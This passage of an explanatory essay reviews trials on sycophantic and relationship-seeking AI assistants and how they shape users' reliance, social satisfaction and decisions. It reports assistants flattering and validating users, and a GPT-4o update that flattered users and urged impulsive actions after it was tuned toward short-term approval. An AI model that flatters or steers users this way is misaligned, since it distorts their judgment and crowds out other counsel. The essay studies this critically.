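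Even a precise figure would be hard to interpret, because the assistants gave different advice. If Ruth has already decided to end the friendship and the assistant tells her to end it, she can truthfully say that she strongly intends to follow its advice. A neutral assistant that sets out several points of view gives her less advice to follow. Some of the difference in intentions may therefore reflect plans people already had, which is also why follow rates overstate an agreeable assistant's influence. The content of the advice matters too. The researchers found that the sycophantic assistant's advice focused more on the user's own interests and less on other people's.

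The effect on intentions did not grow over the three weeks. Of the measures participants completed after each conversation, only their feeling that the assistant understood them rose. The others, including participants' certainty, stayed flat or declined slightly. The feeling of being understood also rose with the neutral assistant, but more slowly and from a lower level.

The groups did differ in whom they wanted to ask for advice. Most participants still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to their assistant, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (a standardised effect of 0.19). The difference appeared early and stayed much the same, so it looks more like an effect of the assistant's style than of accumulated use. It was statistically linked to feeling understood and to finding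 the conversations helpful, but not to feeling more certain.

Two companion experiments suggest why. In one, with 228 people, participants wanted much more understanding (0.77) and validation (0.64) from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical advice about equally from both. In the other, with 391 people, the sycophantic assistant scored well above the neutral one on emotional support (an effect of 0.54) and validation (0.73), which people look for in friends, so it competes with Ruth's sister more directly than a neutral assistant does.

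Participants with the sycophantic assistant also became less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not spend less time with other people. The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction to participants comparing the people in their lives unfavorably with the assistant. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the assistant, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13 points.

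None of these effects was concentrated among people with few social ties, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI at the start. If Ruth becomes less inclined to ask her sister, she will have fewer other opinions to weigh against the assistant's view of the quarrel. But the trial measured inclinations, and time spent with others did not fall, so there is no evidence that participants had stopped discussing their problems with other people.

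### Four weeks with a model that seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a friendlier model gains more influence over a longer period. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the model warmer or colder by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity and varying the pattern's strength. The warmest version joked, claimed feelings and showed an interest in the user as a friend would, while the coldest was formal and distant. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and to use a model that did or did not remember earlier conversations.

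Each week, participants rated their reliance on the model. The score, from 0 to 100, combined wishing they could discuss problems with it between sessions and having used its information or acted on its advice. Relationship-seeking models raised reliance by only 2.7 points compared with relationship-avoiding ones. Discussing personal topics instead of policy raised it by 8.6 points, and this gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

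The growing gap is the best evidence here that influence accumulates, but it is weak evidence about whether people follow advice. People who debate policy with a chatbot get little they could act on during the week, much like the hobby group in the UK trial. The score also includes wanting to talk to the model, so the gap could have widened even if nobody followed more advice.

The warmer models were also much more sycophantic. On standard tests, the rate of sycophantic answers rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, though participants experienced a somewhat narrower range of settings. If sycophancy strongly increased how far people acted on advice, one might expect warmth to have made a difference of more than 2.7 points. However, warmth and sycophancy changed together, and participants may have trusted a formal model for other reasons.

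Memory had few effects, although people clearly noticed it. Models that sought a relationship seemed to remember more, even when they had no memory. An assistant that seems to know the user may influence them about as much as one that does.

### How influence adds up

An assistant's total influence on a person's decisions is roughly its average influence per conversation multiplied by the number of conversations. Suppose that an agreeable assistant, compared with a neutral one, makes someone five percentage points more likely to do what they were already leaning toward. If they consult it on 40 decisions in a year, they will go ahead with about two that they would have dropped with the neutral one. If they like the agreeable assistant enough to consult it on 50, the number rises to about 2.5. An effect too small to notice in one conversation can therefore change a few decisions a year.

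The multiplication does not work when someone keeps returning to the same decision. Suppose Ruth rates the case for confronting her friend at 70 out of 100, and each conversation closes 20% of the remaining gap between her rating and the assistant's. If the assistant's rating stays at 90, hers will be 74 after one conversation, 83 after five and 88 after ten. Each conversation moves her less than the one before, and she never passes 90.

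An agreeable assistant shifts its position as the user's view changes. If it always takes a position ten points beyond Ruth's current view, each conversation moves her up by two points. She will be at 72 after one conversation, 80 after five and 90 after ten, and will keep rising until she reaches the end of the scale. An agreeable assistant can therefore have less influence than one with a firm opinion in a single conversation, but more over a month. Chandra and colleagues found a more extreme version of this in simulated conversations, where some users became almost certain of something false over 100 rounds.

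Ruth might not behave like this. She could tire of hearing the same thing, talk to her sister between conversations, or learn to expect the slant and discount it. Ratings of certainty stayed flat in the three-week trial, but it was not designed to test for a steady rise, since participants chose a topic afresh each time and the assistants kept no memory of earlier conversations. None of the three trials followed one decision through several conversations, though someone preoccupied with a quarrel might well use an assistant that way.

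### Whether people return to agreeable assistants

Studies disagree about whether agreement makes people more likely to return to an assistant, partly because they compared agreeable assistants with different alternatives. In the *Science* experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more eager to return to an agreeing assistant than to a disapproving one. In the comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues, a majority preferred a sycophantic assistant to neutral and challenging ones. But participants in the 30-task experiment did not want more sycophancy than an ordinary assistant gave them.

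The appeal may also fade sooner than first impressions suggest. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated how engaging the models were on a 100-point scale. Models that sought a relationship started 11 points ahead of those that avoided one, but were only four points ahead by the twentieth session, because people had grown bored with them and had come to like the others more.

However, people can want more of something they enjoy less. After four weeks, participants who had used the warmer models were sadder that their conversations were over and rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek companionship from AI in future. A separate group who had only one conversation showed no significant effect a month later, so the effect seems to require repeated use. About 23% of people in the four-week trial came to like the model less while becoming sadder each week to stop. The researchers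 estimate that a relationship-seeking model causes this pattern in one extra person for every 23 who use it, or one for every 11 if they also discuss personal topics. People who want companionship don't necessarily want advice, but those who open an app for company may well end up asking it what to do.

People may also change what they ask for. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed 95,000 messages from the three-week trial and counted those that asked the assistant to make a judgment or decision for the user, rather than help them think. People with the sycophantic assistant made more of these requests. The requests became more common over the three weeks, but no faster with the sycophantic assistant than with the others. The researchers also found that these requests increased over time in chat histories donated by 52 people. The donors had underestimated how often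 they made such requests, and many were unhappy when they found out. The histories come from use that nobody was paid for, but 52 volunteers may not be typical, and the trend could reflect better models as much as growing dependence.

The companies that run assistants have much better data on who returns. The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates became key measures of success for ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over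 time. This shows that a company can make an assistant more sycophantic by giving users what they approve of in the moment, but not that those users would have come back more often.

Dropout rates in the trials give a little evidence about behaviour. In the three-week trial, about 16% of people with an assistant did not finish, and the share did not differ significantly between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions. Kirk and colleagues also found no difference in dropout between warm and cold models. People were paid to stay, so a modest preference probably would not have affected whether they finished. Still, large numbers of people do not seem to have disliked the challenging assistant enough to give up the pay.

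Making today's assistants more agreeable would therefore probably not increase the number of conversations much. Making them openly critical might reduce it, since most of the evidence that people prefer agreement comes from comparisons with assistants that criticised or challenged them. If Ruth's assistant told her she had treated her friend unfairly, she might be less likely to follow its advice or to ask it about the next quarrel.
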